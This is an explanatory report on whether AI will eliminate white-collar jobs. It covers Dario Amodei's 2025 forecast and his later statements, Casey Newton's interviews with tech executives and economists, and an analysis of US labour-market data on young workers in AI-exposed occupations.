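# Casey Newton on AI and jobs, and Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar work

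## What did Dario Amodei warn about white-collar jobs, and what has he said since?

Casey Newton is a technology journalist in San Francisco who writes mainly about AI and the large internet platforms. He was Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, for years before founding the newsletter Platformer in October 2020. He says it has more than 200,000 readers a week. He is also known for *Hard Fork*, the New York Times podcast he started with the columnist Kevin Roose in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, as Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times*. Neither man still hosts it. In June 2026, Roush reported in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* that Roose would leave the paper in August to start an AI media venture with Newton. The two now host *Machine Gods*, a show about AI. Roose says it comes out twice a week in partnership with NPR, the US public radio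 network.

Newton has reported and argued at length about whether AI will take people's jobs. The question became a public argument in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs (junior office jobs in fields such as law, finance, consulting or software). Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and employs Newton's fiancé.

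In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton says that his partner joined Anthropic as a software engineer in January 2025 and that they got engaged in February 2026. His partner found the job independently, shares no confidential information with him and does not act as a source. They live together and split household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. Newton links to this disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column never mentions Anthropic. When he writes about Amodei's forecast, he is judging the foresight and sincerity of the head of his fiancé's employer, and a reader could reasonably suspect him of going easy on Amodei, or of being hard on him to show that he isn't biased.

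### The interview of May 2025

In Axios's *Behind the Curtain* column of 28 May 2025, Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Both claims are Axios's paraphrase. The closest statement in Amodei's own words is a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

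The US workforce, counting both people in work and people looking for it, is about 170 million, so the 10% to 20% unemployment Amodei warned of would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work. The official rate in June 2026 was 4.2% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*), or roughly 7 million people. Amodei was therefore describing an extra 10 to 27 million unemployed.

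Nobody can do the same calculation for the claim about entry-level jobs, because Amodei did not define or count them. He named technology, finance, law and consulting. The only head count in the column, "tens of millions of jobs", is Axios's own. In a long essay in January 2026, he again named fields but gave no total. He wrote in one place that AI could "displace" half of these jobs and in another that they would be "disrupted", though a disrupted job may still exist. Anyone who wants to check the forecast will first have to choose a definition.

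The two claims also fit together only loosely. If half of all entry-level white-collar jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, that alone would raise unemployment from 4.2% to 10% only if there were about 20 million such jobs to begin with, or one in eight of all jobs in the country. Reaching 20% would take about 54 million, roughly a third of all jobs, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of "entry-level". Unemployment of 20% would also require heavy losses among other workers, and Amodei did not tell Axios where those would fall.

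The forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The first date has passed without a jump in unemployment, which rules out the fastest version of the forecast but not the slower ones.

Amodei based his warning on how companies use AI. Anthropic's data at the time showed people using it mainly for augmentation, meaning help with work they still did themselves. He expected use to shift towards automation, with the AI doing the work, in "as little as a couple of years or less". According to Axios, Amodei and others feared that companies would adopt agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own, and would stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff. The public would notice late because the first jobs lost would be ones that employers never advertised. The evidence that this had already begun was thin. Axios listed recent cuts at Microsoft,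 Walmart and the security company CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason.

When discussing remedies, Amodei said "the first step is warn". He pointed to the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations use Claude, and he expected taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". His most concrete idea was a "token tax", named after the units of text that AI models process. Each time a customer paid to use a model, perhaps 3% of the revenue would go to the government for redistribution. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. But raising $1 trillion in a year at 3% would take about $33 trillion of revenue, more than the whole US economy produces. In his January essay, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application companies together taking in about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on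 that would raise $90 billion, or about $2,600 a year for each of 34 million unemployed people.

### Tasks, jobs and the Jevons paradox

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a task and a job. A first-year associate at a law firm reviews documents, but also drafts letters, takes instructions and sits in on meetings. If the firm hands the document review to an AI model, it has automated one task, but it hasn't automated the job until machines do all the others too. Economists score an occupation's "AI exposure" by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Even an occupation with a high score, where AI can help with eight tasks out of ten, might shrink or grow, depending on how much more of its output people want once it gets cheaper.

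White-collar employment could grow because of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that as steam engines became more efficient, and coal therefore cheaper to use, Britain burned more coal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies the idea to lawyers: AI makes each lawyer more productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and the country ends up with more lawyers.

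If AI does 90% of the work on each contract, a lawyer can produce ten times as many contracts, so firms need the same number of lawyers only if clients want ten times as many contracts. If clients want three times as many, firms need 30% of the lawyers they had. If AI does 99% of the work, demand would have to grow a hundredfold to keep the number of lawyers steady.

### What Amodei has said since

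In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepted that earlier technologies had followed the Jevons pattern. He gave the example of farming, where ploughs and threshing machines took over more and more of the work while farmers' productivity and wages rose. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then people could move to factories. He wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course.

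One reason was speed, which makes the transition more painful even if the labour market eventually recovers. Another was breadth. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could once have tried the others. AI threatens all of them at the same time, and may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He also worried that AI was advancing from lower levels of ability to higher ones, and that the people it overtook first could not simply retrain. His last reason bears most directly on the Jevons paradox, which depends on people keeping some part of the job while demand catches up. AI companies work on that remaining part by collecting tasks that a model fails at and training the next model on them.

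This argument is good for weaknesses of skill, but weaker where a client wants a person to be accountable for the work or simply prefers to deal with one. Amodei conceded that he was less certain about tasks that need a human touch, though he doubted there were enough of them for everyone.

He also used the essay to correct a misreading. Some critics had taken him to mean that AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed that it probably was not. He thought AI able to do most or all jobs might be only a year or two away, but that businesses would take longer to adopt it, hence the range of one to five years. He repeated the figure of one half, as he had at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He did not repeat the forecast of 10–20% unemployment. (The same figures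 do appear in the essay, as a possible annual rate of economic growth.)

In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York, alongside JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. This was less of a change of narrative than Lichtenberg suggested, because Amodei had made the same 90/10 argument in January, when he also said he expected it not to hold. He didn't repeat that prediction in May, but he did add that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain could produce "this big disruption". He said companies could either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they had.

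A month later, in June, Amodei emphasised job loss again in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He raised the possibility of "significant enduring job loss" and wrote that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom"; he wanted policymakers and companies to have time to adapt. He also proposed more than he had when he suggested the token tax, including incentives for employers to keep staff and, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that he would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

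Anthropic published its own plans alongside the essay. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* the company prepared for three situations:

- At about 5% unemployment, it proposed training grants and wage insurance, which covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job.
- At 10%, it wanted expanded unemployment insurance, and asked policymakers to consider encouraging firms to manage displacement gradually.
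- At unprecedented levels, it suggested new taxes and lasting income support, possibly including a basic income.

The 10% case is the bottom of the range Amodei had given Axios a year earlier, and the 5% case is less than a point above the unemployment rate in June 2026. Anthropic did not say which case it expected. In the full document, *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), it wrote that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

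In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Several readers took this as a sign that Anthropic was softening again, though Amodei did not write the statement. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic described how the US job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. The headline's figure, one in five within four years, refers to white-collar jobs in general, so it can't be compared directly with Amodei's warning about half of entry-level ones.

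The warning was still circulating on 25 November, when Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, described it as a risk for the next five years. May 2030 remains the date for judging the forecast, because restarting the five years with each retelling would make it impossible to prove wrong. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, a very short item of 7 December, reports that Amodei thinks job risks could slow the introduction of AI in the United States, but that he opposes a unilateral pause by the US industry. The item doesn't say on what occasion he made the remark, and it deserves little weight.

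Amodei did not withdraw either number in any of these statements. He repeated his warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and explained its timing, but left the unemployment range out of the January essay. He first expected the Jevons paradox not to hold, then later treated it as a real possibility, with the same reservation about speed both times.

### Altman's admission and the charge of marketing

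Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has gone further in revising his view. In 2025 Axios presented him as the optimist and Amodei as the pessimist, but he too had expected junior office jobs to disappear quickly. In late May 2026 he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, by video, that he had expected AI to have eliminated more of them by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, as reported in TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, writes that Altman had underestimated the "human part" of employment, and that automatic replies on Slack and email helped to change his mind. His admission is about the speed of job losses, so it counts against predictions of large losses by mid-2026 but is little guide to 2030.

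Some critics doubt that the warnings were meant as forecasts. When a chief executive says that his software can replace half of a bank's junior analysts, he is also promoting it to the bank. The writer Alberto Romero and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have raised this objection. Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting his company's products, which supports their case. Kahn called the January essay in part a "novella-length marketing message" because its prescriptions fit Anthropic's brand so well, but he did not think Amodei was insincere.

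Amodei told Axios that critics say "You're just hyping it up", and that they should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He added that the makers of the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. His reply gives people a reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether he has a commercial motive. His tax proposals are better evidence of sincerity, since a levy on AI revenue would cost Anthropic money, though only if it were enacted. The May briefing also counts against the theory that his warnings are marketing. Amodei gave a milder account there, even though an event about financial services with the head of JPMorgan on stage would have been a good place to use alarm as a sales pitch.

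Amodei's past predictions are more useful than his motives for judging his warning. Early in 2025, Kahn recalls, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. By January 2026 that was largely true inside Anthropic, where Claude had written almost all of Claude Cowork, but at most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. Amodei had been roughly right about what the models could do but much too early about how fast other companies would use them, and junior jobs at those companies depend on how fast they adopt AI.

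## What did the people Newton interviewed say about AI taking jobs?

Newton asked seven people about AI taking jobs in a weekly podcast series that ran from 13 May to 23 June 2026. Five of them run or work for technology companies: Aaron Levie of Box, James Manyika of Google, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, Eugenia Kuyda of the start-up Wabi, and Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The other two study work: the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards and Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Newton didn't interview anyone for the series who had lost a job to AI or was looking for a first job.

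Newton had expected more of the executives to predict job losses. Most told him that AI would increase demand for software engineers and other office workers. Kuyda was the first guest to flatly disagree, in the sixth episode, Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*. Newton's theory, which he shared with Kinder in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, was that people at technology companies have an incentive to calm him down, because a frightened public boos AI at graduations and fights new data centres. Amodei's critics, by contrast, accuse him of predicting job losses to advertise his product.

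The incentive depends partly on what a company sells. Box, where Levie is chief executive, stores and secures documents for other businesses. Software companies like Box have usually charged for each employee who uses the product, so Levie does better if his customers keep their staff.

### The last mile and the demand for more work

Levie thinks people are bad at judging each other's jobs. People who use AI at work see everything they still have to fix, but assume it can do all of an accountant's job. In Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*, he said that when an amateur gets AI to write a program or a contract, the result is "the first 80% of the job", and that all of the profession's value is in the other 20%. He calls that 20% the last mile, meaning the checking, context and judgement left to people. For example, an accountant has to ask the right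 questions and notice what the client forgot to mention, and an engineer has to keep the software running and get up in the night when someone attacks it.

Levie has also written that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are so far from the last mile of the work (Angelo, 2026). He is a chief executive himself, and most of his evidence is anecdotal.

His second claim is that the last mile keeps growing. Once AI can do 90% of a project, clients ask for a bigger project, and the same work becomes "the new 50%". He described asking an AI agent to list the 50 largest companies in a city he was about to visit, with the head of technology at each. That took perhaps half an hour. He then spent two hours emailing those executives and wondered whether to hire someone to do it full time.

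Levie also expects drug companies, banks and manufacturers to hire the kind of engineers they could never hire away from Google, because a project that once needed 30 to 50 engineers now needs five to ten. He predicts there will be more software engineers in three years than there are today. But with teams that small, companies must take on five or six times as many projects to keep the same number of engineers employed. Levie gave good reasons to expect new projects, but no evidence that there will be that many.

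Manyika, a senior vice president at Google who used to run the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, was more careful about demand. In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he said the world wants far more software than it has. But for some activities, he said, "there's only so much of something the economy needs", and he expects jobs to be lost in those.

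His main argument was about whole jobs, and he estimated that AI could automate about 90% of the tasks in fewer than 10% of occupations. One reason the share is small is that a job's tasks depend on one another, so the slowest task limits how quickly the work gets done. If software drafts a report in a minute but a manager needs a day to approve it, the report still takes a day.

That figure is good evidence that few occupations will disappear, but an occupation can lose many of its workers without being fully automated. The figure also counts occupations rather than workers, and some occupations employ far more people than others.

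Cherny made the boldest prediction about demand. He created and still runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so his job is to automate programmers' work. Newton's fiancé also works at Anthropic. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said that coding was "solved" for the fairly new and simple programs he works on. The model still makes mistakes on the huge codebases of customers such as NASA. He hadn't written a line of code in more than six months. Since the managers and designers on his team now produce software too, he thought the title "software engineer" could start to fade by the end of 2026.

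Cherny said some companies will need fewer engineers and others many more, but he expects 100 times as many people to be writing code, or using agents to write it, in three years. Kuyda said roughly 10 million people worldwide develop phone apps, and 100 times the number of phone app developers alone would be a billion people. Cherny's prediction only makes sense if it counts everyone who makes software, including people like the electrician and the carpenter who were among the winners of a recent Anthropic programming contest. Most of those people would already have another job, so his prediction could come true without creating any new jobs.

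### Is supervising AI a good job?

Newton worried that any work AI leaves to people might be dull. He told Levie that reviewing a machine's output all day could be "pure drudgery". Levie admitted that some engineers already complain of this, but he thought engineering was unusual because so much of it consists of writing text. He said an investment banker would love to stop spending 15 hours moving pictures around a slide deck, and a doctor would happily never type up another set of notes. Manyika answered the same question with "yes and no". He said that somebody with ten agents has to decide what each one should do, which he finds creative.

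Kinder had a good reply to Levie and Manyika, who assume that AI will take the boring tasks and leave the interesting ones. There is no particular reason why it should. She told Newton that doctors are afraid AI will get good at the part of the job they most value, such as diagnosis, not that it will take over their note-taking. Even if the job survives, it may pay less, which she calls de-skilling. Doctors had told her about an untrained person doing an ultrasound scan with AI guidance, work that normally pays $85,000 a year and requires a year of study after school.

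In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, Newton asked Garman about an AI recruiter Amazon now sells, which arranges and conducts voice interviews at any hour with no human involved. Newton thought it sounded close to automating a full job. Garman answered that recruiters would rather look for talented people than type in their details, and that Amazon would "find other things for those folks to do".

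Newton then asked how many occupations have such closely related work for displaced workers to move into. He said spreadsheets eliminated about 400,000 bookkeeping jobs but created 600,000 for accountants, whereas typists displaced by the word processor had to find a completely different kind of work. Garman said he didn't know, but that he saw more hiring whenever he looked into it.

Clara Shih led AI at Salesforce and then built customer-service agents at Meta, where she is still an adviser. She spoke to Newton in August, at the end of a second series that Newton (2026) billed as about productivity. She too had thought that her products would free support staff from routine questions to solve harder problems and build relationships with customers. In Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, she said this had been a little true but had "primarily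 not been true". Newton noted that Salesforce's chief executive credited its agents with letting the company reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000.

Shih now runs the New Work Foundation, a non-profit for entry-level workers, which gives her a reason to stress the problem. But she also helped build these products and promote the optimistic story about them, so her change of mind is more persuasive than a prediction from someone who had always doubted that story.

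It doesn't follow that every job will go the same way. Shih borrows an explanation from the MIT economist David Autor, in which the result depends on which tasks AI takes:

- In customer service and translation, it takes so many that it simply replaces people.
- In software and radiology, it takes the routine tasks and leaves experts with more time for hard ones.
- For taxi drivers, satellite navigation took the expert task, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, and pay fell.

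Shih expects there to be many more software engineers, but she also thinks they will take over work in law, marketing and accounting. If so, some of the new engineering jobs would replace other office jobs. She thinks the most vulnerable workers are those who prepare things for a colleague to use, such as briefs, slides or order forms. She estimates that they hold about one in five roles in companies today.

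### Junior posts

The last mile protects people who already know how to do it. Kinder, at 46, spends much of her time raising money and building partnerships, which AI won't be doing soon, but for the first 15 years of her career she mostly sat and typed. She thinks the jobs in most danger are those a person could do "locked in a closet with a computer", which describes junior office jobs better than senior ones.

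In her essay, Kinder imagines a law firm that keeps its partners but cuts most of the associates who do the research and drafting. The partners make more money, and the firm never hires the people who would have succeeded them. Levie could be right that the last 20% of legal work needs a lawyer, and Amodei could still be right about half of entry-level jobs disappearing. Kinder accepts that cheaper legal services might create enough new demand to save the associates, but she calls this "an empirical question, not a logical guarantee".

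Kuyda already plans her hiring without junior staff. Her previous company, the AI companion app Replika, grew to more than 100 people. At Wabi, which lets people make phone apps by describing them, she wants 10 to 15 outstanding employees with large shareholdings, plus contractors for jobs like accounting. She said the best engineers used to be worth ten ordinary ones but are worth a thousand with agents, so the time they would spend on a beginner is worth more than the beginner's work. She called junior hires "completely unsustainable for a startup" and the public's fear of job loss "super justified". She surely didn't measure the thousandfold figure, and a tiny staff helps advertise a product meant to let amateurs do without professional developers. But she is describing her own hiring decisions, and few of the other guests offered anything as direct.

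Garman called replacing juniors with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard", because they are a company's cheapest employees, haven't picked up bad habits and are willing to learn new tools. When Newton quoted Amodei's forecast, Garman said that half of white-collar jobs might change, but that "wipe out" and "change" are different. Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates this year.

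Amazon has also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. Fortune (2026) put its corporate workforce at about 350,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has written that AI will shrink that workforce. But according to the summary published with the transcript, *Why Amazon is hiring 11,000 junior employees* (2026), Garman said the cuts were meant to flatten the organisation and had nothing to do with AI. The 11,000 figure shows that Amazon still wants beginners, but not that it wants more of them, because it includes interns, and Amazon expects to take on about as many software-engineering interns as in recent years.

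Kuyda and Garman disagree, but they also run very different businesses. Amazon will need experienced managers in 15 years and has the money to train them. A start-up with 15 employees may not last that long, and it can hire people someone else has trained. If enough large companies did the same, nobody would train them.

Newton also asked Edwards whether AI might be stopping employers from creating jobs. She found this more plausible than mass layoffs, since a firm whose staff get more done with a chatbot can grow without hiring. But in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* she argued that a weak labour market could explain almost everything happening to young workers. When lots of people apply for a job, employers ask for more education and experience, which puts beginners at a disadvantage whether or not anyone is using AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, for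 example, employers began requiring master's degrees for jobs that had never needed them.

Shih's experience at Meta illustrates Newton's point. As her team's agents improved, and under heavy pressure to deliver quickly, she took down ads for entry-level jobs she no longer thought she needed to fill. Nobody was fired, so a count of layoffs would not include those jobs. We can't tell from one manager's decisions how common this is. But Newton also cited a Reuters report that Mark Zuckerberg had planned to cut as much as 60% of the company this year, and that the plan failed partly because the agents underperformed.

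### From smaller companies to an "idle class"

Edwards, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist and independent policy consultant, has no AI product to sell. She accepts that a company with 200 employees may come to need only 20, as happened in shoe factories. But she rejects the idea that the other 180 will join what Sam Altman has called an "idle class" and never work again.

She argues that the 180 look for other jobs and the vast majority find them, since by her figure the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. A small number search for much longer, and that number could rise, as it has before. But the US has 170 million workers, and she says the jobs exposed to AI don't employ enough of them to produce a permanent idle class. Single industries have often recovered from recessions, and she thinks the most important factor is whether people across the economy are still spending.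 In March 2020, half of all leisure and hospitality workers lost their jobs within three weeks, which she thinks is worse than anything AI could do in a month. The government replaced much of their income, people started spending again, and the labour market recovered within three years. She doesn't rule out an idle class, but says "a lot has to go wrong" before one could form.

Edwards may be underestimating how many jobs are exposed. She spoke of people in AI and tech, while Kinder's list includes law, finance, consulting, sales and clerical work. The pandemic is also an awkward comparison, because restaurants needed waiters again when they reopened. A company that has automated its document review won't need the reviewers back when business picks up. Edwards says the type of job lost didn't matter in 2020, only the lost income. That is a good argument for supporting people who lose their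 jobs, but it leaves open where their next jobs will come from, and Amodei worries that AI will be good at those too.

Kinder doesn't predict an idle class either. She expects a "messy middle", a long period between today's mostly intact labour market and a future in which machines can do nearly everything. She thinks most jobs will survive this period, with losses concentrated in well-paid office careers. To explain why that future is distant, she asks readers to picture an airport, with its baggage handlers, cleaners, cooks and gate agents, and guess how many of those jobs will be gone in ten years.

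Kinder points to manufacturing as a precedent. By her count, the US lost about 8 million factory jobs over three decades while adding more than five times as many elsewhere, and the places that lost them still suffered terribly. One of her examples is a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties who used to earn about $200,000 a year and now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. Kinder makes clear that he didn't lose his job to AI, but his case shows how far a specialist's pay can fall. In Edwards's account, he also counts as someone who found another job. The two women's forecasts are compatible, because almost everyone could end up working again, but many for far less pay.

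Kinder has acted on this forecast. She recorded the interview on her last day at Brookings, which she was leaving to start an organisation that would look for solutions. She acknowledges that the messy middle is a prediction based on how AI works, "not yet a measurement".

### How fast?

Manyika offered to bet against anyone predicting that half of all jobs will vanish within two years. People had said so two years earlier, he told Newton, and "two years is up". Amodei had made a different forecast, which was only a year old, allowed up to five years and covered entry-level office jobs. Newton finished by asking what they should check in a year's time, and they settled on Manyika's view that AI won't have automated away 10% of jobs, or about 17 million, by then. Manyika could easily be right about that even if Amodei's forecast also comes true.

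Cherny compared AI with the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s but didn't outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Early tractors were expensive, farmers had to learn to use them, and a machine that worked for wheat might be no use for corn. He expects AI to run into similar delays, only much faster. (The comparison is more comforting for the farmers than for the horses.)

Garman, perhaps the most optimistic of the guests about jobs, thinks AI will spread far faster than cloud computing did, and that even slow-moving industries have about 20 months to prepare rather than 20 years. Kinder is much more worried about jobs, but thinks the messy middle could last for decades. If Garman is right about the pace, people will have very little time to learn the new jobs he expects.

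The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, uses the term "the alarmed" for people who expect demand for labour to collapse across large parts of the economy within a few years. None of the seven guests clearly belongs to this camp. Kuyda comes closest, but she was talking mostly about software and junior staff. Newton quoted Amodei's forecast to Manyika and Garman, and both rejected it. Cherny, the only guest from Amodei's own company, didn't defend it and said that anyone who claims to know what will happen is guessing.

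## What do the labour-market data show so far?

In his July 2026 column and his interview with Edwards, Newton relied on five sets of US figures. None shows AI destroying jobs across the economy. Several suggest that people in their early twenties are losing ground in occupations with high AI exposure, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### How an exposure comparison works

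The simplest example comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government agency that counts jobs. In November 2024 it listed 18 occupations in which an effect from AI seemed reasonable to expect, among them customer service representatives and some kinds of secretary. Together they accounted for about 10 million jobs. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reported that employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. (Newton told Edwards that the 0.8% was for "everywhere else", but the 18 occupations are such a small part of the total that this hardly matters.)

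Employment in the 18 occupations fell by 0.2%, or about 20,000 jobs. At the national growth rate, they would have gained about 80,000, so they ended up about 100,000 jobs short. Anyone who attributes that shortfall to AI assumes that these occupations would otherwise have grown at the national rate.

There is little reason to assume so, because the 18 occupations don't resemble one another. Dropping a single one can make AI look much more harmful or not harmful at all. The number of medical secretaries is growing with the boom in health care, and without them employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6%. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, more than six times the net loss for the whole group, and without them employment in the other 17 grew by roughly 1.5%.

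Researchers usually give every occupation an exposure score instead of picking a few. They then rank the occupations, divide them into five groups and compare the most exposed group with the least exposed. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

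Better scores don't solve the main problem, which is that something other than AI may be affecting the same occupations at the same time. The comparison also misses any jobs AI creates elsewhere, and any harm that spreads evenly, for example if laid-off office workers start competing for jobs in shops. The BLS figures are also limited as a test of Amodei's forecast because they come out once a year and the latest set stops in May 2025, the month he gave his warning.

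### Newton's other figures

Newton's main evidence that there is no jobs crisis comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. In Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, he quoted the lab's June 2026 finding that measures of AI use "show no connection to changes in employment or unemployment". The Yale researchers use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They check whether the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI is shrinking, and whether the mix of occupations is changing faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived.

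Their first report, which Kinder co-wrote, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They found that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster, but that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they acknowledged that their method could miss some effects, comparing it to an alarm that would detect a burning house but perhaps not "a small fire starting on the stove".

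Newton looked for smaller effects in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which Stanford researchers run with the payroll company ADP. It follows about 25,000 firms that have used ADP for at least five years. Newton reported that the jobs most exposed to AI had shrunk 0.5%, while the least exposed had grown 0.2%. He also reported that early-career jobs had shrunk 2.7% "this year", while jobs for people aged 35 to 40 had grown 1.6%. The dashboard's headline figures compare a month with the same month a year earlier, so he probably meant the past 12 months. The early-career comparison is between age groups rather than levels of exposure, and young people can have trouble finding work for many reasons besides AI.

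Richardson reported the next figures in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly summary. For June, employment fell 0.2% in the most exposed jobs and rose 0.6% in the least exposed. For July, it rose 0.1% and 1.1% respectively. The most exposed jobs had stopped shrinking, but the gap between the groups had grown from 0.7 percentage points in Newton's figures to 1 point. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs was down 3% on the year in July, after a 4.3% fall in June. It had been falling for 34 months in a row.

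The dashboard page, last updated on 21 October, also reports figures for young men and young women separately. Over a year, young men's employment fell 3.1% in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew 1.1% in the least exposed. Young women's employment fell 5.4% in the most exposed jobs and 3.6% in the least exposed, so exposure to AI can explain only part of their losses.

Newton saw a more worrying sign in the growth of software job postings. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, US postings for software developers had risen almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings overall fell 7%. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Newton concluded that employers were giving AI the work that juniors used to do.

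The 71% is weak evidence for this. In a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that senior roles made up 69.3% of all software postings in early 2026, so the additional postings had almost the same mix of seniority as the existing ones. Across all occupations, entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose almost 15%, which supports Newton's point better.

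Job postings also give mixed evidence on whether exposure to AI is bad for jobs. Between 2022 and 2026, postings fell most in the most exposed occupations, but in the last of those years they generally recovered most in the same occupations. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29% in September, down from 40% in July. Not every posting leads to a hire, however, and payroll figures for young workers show no comparable recovery.

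Newton's last figure, which he put to Edwards, was a fall of about 1% since late 2022 in employment in the most exposed sectors. It comes from the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, and covers everyone who works in industries such as computer systems design, whatever their job. Wages in these industries had risen faster than the national average, and J. Scott Davis, who wrote the study, said that if AI were simply automating jobs "we would expect both wages and employment to decline" (quoted by Fortune (2026)). He thinks AI is making experienced workers more productive. But average pay also rises when a firm stops hiring beginners, because the average then includes fewer low salaries.

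### The "Canaries" paper

The dashboard grew out of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper that three Stanford economists first circulated in August 2025. For the latest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched each job title to an occupation, sorted these into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

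From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each set of jobs had at the start, the exposed set had 89 at the end and the other had 110. The exposed figure is 19% lower, which is the paper's main estimate. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

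The economists found that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not pushing more of them out. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

Earlier versions gave a relative decline of 13% and then, in the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in November 2025, 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that compared young workers within the same firm, to allow for firms that were struggling for other reasons. The 19% is a simple comparison without that adjustment, so the three figures can't be read as a single trend. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened, but by less than the headlines suggest.

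The within-firm result has weakened. The economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations, then reran the original test on the new data. For the most exposed group, the estimated decline shrank from about 11% to about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance. For the second most exposed group, the test still found a decline, of about 12%. With looser rules about which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed group is about 7% and statistically significant. Because the result depends this much on such choices, it needs support from other data.

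The support is partial. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey. The margin of error on the smaller figure includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The economists' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

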